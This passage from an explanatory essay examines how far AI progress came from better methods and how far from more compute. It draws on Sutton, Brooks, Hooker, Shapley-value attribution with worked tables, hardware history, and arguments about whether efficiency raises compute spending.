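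Sutton's claim is about which methods win, and it is consistent with methods being important. He recommends search and learning, which people had to invent and refine, and he attributes the defeat of hand-built systems both to massive computation and to the fact that "a means was found to put it to good use". On a scaling curve, a hand-built system starts ahead but levels off, while a general method improves faster with compute. Sutton therefore assumes that the value of a good method depends on scale.

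Built-in knowledge can still help as compute grows. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's networks had steeper scaling curves with the rotational symmetry of physics built in, although Sutton lists symmetries among the things researchers should leave a system to discover for itself.

A week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that AI's successes had all taken a lot of human ingenuity, which had only moved elsewhere. People designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture, chose the training procedure and labelled the images. Brooks wanted comparisons between solutions to count everything each one required, including this human work and the energy used.

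Brooks also expected that making a network learn what convolution builds in would raise the compute needed by many orders of magnitude. That was wrong for Vision Transformers (ViTs), which needed less compute than convolutional networks when training images were plentiful. But Brooks's broader point about ingenuity holds up well, because a ViT still applies the same weights to every patch of an image, and it did well with fewer images only after people worked out a better training recipe.

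Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can also succeed because it suits the available chips and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), she questions how much further compute will carry progress. She describes the link between training compute and performance as uncertain and quickly changing, and points to small models that outperform much larger ones. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* cites two of her examples, Llama 3 8B beating Falcon 180B and Aya 23 8B beating BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Hooker credits techniques that add little training compute, such as training models to follow instructions or to learn from another model's output.

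These examples show that compute was not the only source of progress, but they don't measure how much it still contributes. A small model can take a lot of compute to train. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about as much as a 180-billion-parameter one if it is trained on 22 times as much text. A small model that learns from a larger model's output also relies on the compute used to train the larger one.

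Hooker's case is stronger on the limits of scaling laws, which predict a model's loss more reliably than its performance on particular tasks. They predict commercial value even less reliably. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although its technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws. Hooker also co-founded Adaption Labs, and so has a commercial interest in the question. Emergence Capital's *Adaptable AI for an Adapting World* (2026) describes the company's founding conviction as "scale alone is no longer enough".

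### Dividing the credit between two causes

It is tempting to settle the matter by asking what share of progress came from methods and what share from compute. When each makes the other more valuable, the question has no single answer. Suppose four systems get these scores on a test:

| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 10 | 20 |
| New method | 11 | 50 |

The total improvement is 40 points. If the developer adopts the new method first, the score rises from 10 to 11 and then to 50, so the method gets credit for 1 point and compute for 39. If the developer adds compute first, the score rises from 10 to 20 and then to 50, so compute gets credit for 10 points and the method for 30. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), on the same problem in financial forecasting, points out that every order accounts for the whole difference exactly,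 but the amount credited to each cause can vary greatly with the order.

The Shapley value avoids choosing an order by averaging over all of them:

credit to the method = ½·[(11 − 10) + (50 − 20)] = 15.5

credit to compute = ½·[(20 − 10) + (50 − 11)] = 24.5

*Why did the distribution change?* (2021) lists the conditions that only this average meets. The credits add up to the total, two causes that always contribute the same amount get equal credit, and a cause that never contributes gets none. When two scores are added, each cause's credit for the combined score is the sum of its credits for the two scores.

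The average is therefore a fair way to divide a known total when no order deserves priority. It doesn't predict the effect of changing only one thing, and no single change in the table moves the score by 15.5 points. Without extra compute, the new method would have added 1 point. If the developer with high compute went back to the old method, the score would fall by 30.

The reason is that the average splits the joint effect equally. Alone, the method adds 1 point and compute adds 10, so the other 29 of the 40 points appear only when both change, and each cause gets half of them. The credits would also be 15.5 and 24.5 in a table where the new method scores 25.5 with low compute and the old method scores 34.5 with high compute. But in that table the method adds 15.5 points at either level of compute, so a freeze on compute would matter far less than in the original table.

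With two causes, the difference between their credits always equals the difference between the two mixed cases, here 20 − 11 = 9. Ho and colleagues describe how Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) measured such cases for SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. They ran 2019 solvers on computers from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so averaging would credit solvers and hardware about equally, whether their joint effect was large or small.

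### The answer also depends on the units

Even the size of the joint effect depends on how one measures performance. The fitted curves of Gundlach and colleagues give these values for excess loss:

| | 10^16 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 1.33 |
| Transformer | 2.80 | 0.78 |

The Transformer lowers excess loss by about 0.56 at both levels of compute. By this measure, it accounts for 22% of the total reduction whichever change comes first, and architecture and compute don't seem to interact. But 0.56 is 17% of the LSTM's excess loss in the small run and 42% in the large one. If one divides the logarithm of the improvement instead, the Transformer's share is 12% or 37%, depending on the order. The LSTM figure for 10^22 FLOP is extrapolated far beyond the experiment's runs, but the arithmetic would be the same with better data.

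Unlike a share of credit, compute-equivalent gain doesn't depend on whether one measures loss or its logarithm. Two runs with equal loss also have equal log loss, so the gain rises from 7 to 340 in either unit. Compute-equivalent gain is therefore a better way to test whether a method and compute are complements.

Published shares also depend on an assumption about mixed cases, such as an old method run with more compute. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated their analysis of image recognition in different units, and the shares hardly changed. For the progress from AlexNet to ViT-H/14, for example, the change of units moved the share credited to methods from 44% to 43%. But they predicted how old methods would have done with more compute by using a fitted formula that has the same slope for every method.

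Ho and colleagues made a similar assumption for language models. They attribute 79% of the improvement from a 2016 LSTM to a 2018 Transformer to a larger model and 21% to better methods, using a formula that assumes the LSTM would have benefited from growth as the Transformer did. They acknowledge that the Transformer may have made some of the gains from compute possible by providing a convenient way to use compute productively.

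### How chips shaped the methods

Compute affects which methods researchers develop, not only how well those methods perform. Hooker's main example is the long delay before deep neural networks became popular. Researchers had most of the components decades earlier. They invented backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to change each weight in a network, in the 1960s, reinvented it twice, and had used it to train a convolutional network by 1989.

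The ordinary processors of the time were badly suited to multiplying large matrices, which is most of the work in training, because they spent much of their time moving numbers to and from memory. Some groups built special chips for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s, but there was no consumer market to pay for improving them. Graphics processors (GPUs) had such a market because of video games, and in the 2000s researchers found that GPUs could also train neural networks. Hooker compares a 2012 project that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats with one published a year later that did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

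This is good evidence that cheap parallel chips helped determine which method succeeded, because gamers paid for the chips before neural networks were an important use for them. The delay also had other causes, such as the lack of large collections of labelled photographs. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to tell how an idea would have done on different hardware.

The LSTM may have partly lost the hardware lottery, since the modified LSTMs that Danieli and colleagues trained in parallel predicted text about as well as Transformers of similar size. Hooker's own example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors, but its unusual operations are very slow on GPUs.

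Successful methods then influence the design of the next chips. According to Hooker, a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers prefer to support methods they expect to last. Google's TPUs, for example, speed up the matrix multiplication that neural networks need. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that designing chips around Transformers could leave other approaches, such as generating text by diffusion, without efficient hardware even if they would be better in the long run. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) suggests that researchers could counter this by writing algorithms for expected hardware before it is widely available, which would also help create a market for that hardware.

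### How better methods increase spending on compute

Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the growth in training compute. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the largest training systems became about 160 times more powerful over four years, while the computing power that a dollar buys rose by 1.39x a year, or about 3.7x over the same period. The remaining factor of about 43 came from spending more money. To spend that much, developers had to expect a good return, which depends on their methods.

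In January 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, which was inexpensive to train. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, and many commentators predicted that efficient methods would reduce the demand for chips. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued the opposite in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A method that doubles efficiency would let a developer reach 40% for $5 million, but Amodei expected companies to keep spending at least $10 million and train a better model, because more capable systems are so valuable.

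Whether they should spend more depends on what the extra ability is worth. In Amodei's illustration, doubling efficiency raises the score of a $10 million model from 40% to 46%, but multiplying the budget by ten still adds 20 points. If every point were worth the same, the most profitable budget would not change. It would rise only if later points were worth more than earlier ones. Amodei thinks they are, since a tenfold increase in budget could be the difference between an undergraduate's skill and a PhD's.

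A scale-dependent method gives a developer another reason to spend more on compute. If the method makes each tenfold increase in compute yield 25 points instead of 20, the most profitable budget rises by a quarter, even if the value of a point stays the same.

Matthew Barnett reached the same conclusion as Amodei in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*. (Peter Barnett, who catalogued the compute behind past innovations, is a different researcher.) Matthew Barnett argues that better methods increase spending because they improve the best model a large budget can produce, and because they make AI services cheaper, so customers may use AI in place of other things, such as human labour. Methods that only make existing models cheaper to copy do much less to improve the best model. Barnett gives distillation as an example, and contrasts it with DeepSeek's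 changes to the network itself, which should also help in training runs larger than any done at the time.

Barnett is wary of the popular comparison with the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total consumption. This happens in only some markets. More efficient cars, for instance, mostly just save fuel. As computers got cheaper, spending on them rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US GDP in 2000, but that share then fell even though prices kept falling. Barnett suggests that buyers already had most of the computers they wanted. AI spending could level off for the same reason, but Barnett expects it to keep growing if AI can do much of the work that people do now.

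As evidence, Barnett notes that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while methods were improving. This disproves the claim that better methods always reduce spending, but it doesn't show how much of the rise better methods caused, because investors were also responding to the success of larger models. The forecast has held up so far. A November 2026 estimate on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page puts the growth in computing capacity at 2.6x in a year.

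### Could either have advanced alone?

Gundlach and colleagues call compute and better methods "two tightly coupled forces". Some writers go further and treat them as inseparable. Henry Josephson, in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. If that were true of all progress, methods would stop improving whenever compute stopped growing.

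Several methods looked useless or harmful in early, small-scale tests, including sparse attention in a small model and the first ViTs on a small dataset. Scale-dependent changes also account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct in large runs.

The Transformer's inventors used eight chips, so it is too strong to say that developing it needed large amounts of compute. Peter Barnett estimates that about half of the innovations in two leading models would have been possible under strict caps on compute.

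A 2022 experiment by Andrej Karpathy supports both explanations. Karpathy took the convolutional network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits, and added later techniques such as dropout and the AdamW optimizer. According to Ho and colleagues, this reduced the error rate by 60% without changing the model's size. Erdil and Besiroglu add that it took no extra data or compute. These techniques would therefore have been valuable in 1989. But Karpathy also tried a miniature vision transformer with the same compute as the old network, and it performed badly.

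Other gains, including those from better normalization and better training text, don't depend on larger training runs either. Compute can also bring progress without new methods, since an LSTM's loss keeps falling as its training runs grow.

The evidence therefore gives stronger support to the claim that methods and compute have depended on each other historically than to the general claim that neither can advance without the other. Convolutional networks needed GPUs and large datasets before they could take over computer vision, and companies would have had little reason to buy so many AI chips without methods that could use them. The general claim would be true only if the new method gave no improvement at low compute and extra compute gave no improvement with the old method, which would leave both mixed cases in the table of four scores at 10. Many real methods improve results at both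 low and high compute.

It is harder to know how long methods could improve if compute stopped growing everywhere. Patel and Han's experiment shows that a developer on a fixed budget can benefit from six years of new model recipes and data. But the people who developed these had growing compute for their experiments, so the result doesn't show that they would have found the same improvements without that growth.
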